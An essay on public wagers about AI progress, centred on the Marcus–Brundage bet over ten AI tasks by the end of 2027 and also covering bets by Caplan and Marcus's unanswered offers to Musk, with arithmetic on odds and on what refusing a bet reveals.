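Bets about what AI can do are easier to settle, because both sides should be alive afterwards. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on December 30, 2024, sets out a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. It lists ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-quality scientific discoveries with little human help. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

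At these odds, Brundage needs a 10/11 chance of winning, or about 91%, to break even. An early forecast by 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%. On that estimate, he would lose control of about $16,000 in donations on average.

Brundage's financial stake is smaller than it looks because both men promised to donate their share whoever wins, and the winner only chooses where the money goes. If Brundage thinks Marcus's charity is nearly as good as his own, he loses little by being wrong, apart from some credibility. The announcement also says that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and that readers shouldn't infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Marcus could expect to come out ahead at these odds even if he thought he was quite unlikely to win, so his acceptance shows only that he put Brundage's chance of winning below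 91%.

The bet is still open. On September 2, 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had completed "approximately zero" of the tasks. He has an obvious interest in a low count, and he wrote before the autumn's mathematical results. OpenAI has since published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, as Todd reports. The independent panel judging the bet has broad discretion and might accept some of this work as a discovery of Nobel quality, although the task asks for scientific discoveries that change a field's basic assumptions. Even then, Brundage would need seven more tasks. The remaining tasks include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer prize and screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and if AI fails at both of those, it must complete all the others. The panel may take months to decide.

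The terms also show how much work it takes to make a bet clear. One task was to translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. After a mathematician raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to proofs that rely on results already in computer libraries, with a proposed test of 20 papers and no failures allowed. For another task, the judges will have to decide whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer, with much less specific criteria.

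### Why few people bet

Even people with strong opinions about AI have good reasons not to bet on them. Agreeing on terms takes time, the other side may not pay, and money tied up for years could earn interest elsewhere. The value of money may also depend on the result. If AI makes everyone rich, winning $1,000 will matter less than it does now, and if AI is about to kill everyone, saving the winnings is pointless. A person who expects either outcome would ask for better odds than their beliefs alone would justify.

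Some bettors have looked for outcomes that people would be alive to measure. Caplan has a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on whether AI will transform world output within 20 years. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan reports that Karnofsky thinks his own side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period. Karnofsky can therefore win only if something unprecedented happens, so the bet is a real test of his view of AI. Official statistics might miss what AIs produce for each other, so Caplan had to promise to count it.

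A small bet can also be a form of publicity. The $100 that Caplan paid Yudkowsky is trivial for two well-known writers, and both gained attention from it. Larger stakes give better evidence of belief, but they exclude people who can't afford to lose and favour those who enjoy risk.

Marcus treats a refusal to bet as revealing. Elon Musk, who owns a large share of the AI developer xAI, predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against each prediction, and Musk didn't reply to either offer. Musk could afford to lose, so the size of the bets can't explain his silence. He may doubt his own forecasts, or he may have seen no reason to give a critic more publicity.

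Refusing a public bet is weak evidence of insincerity because almost everyone refuses. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that sincere forecasters turn down public bets 90% of the time and insincere ones 99% of the time. A refusal would raise the chance that the forecaster is insincere only from 50% to 52%. Accepting would raise the chance that they are sincere from 50% to 91%, if they stood to lose something they cared about.
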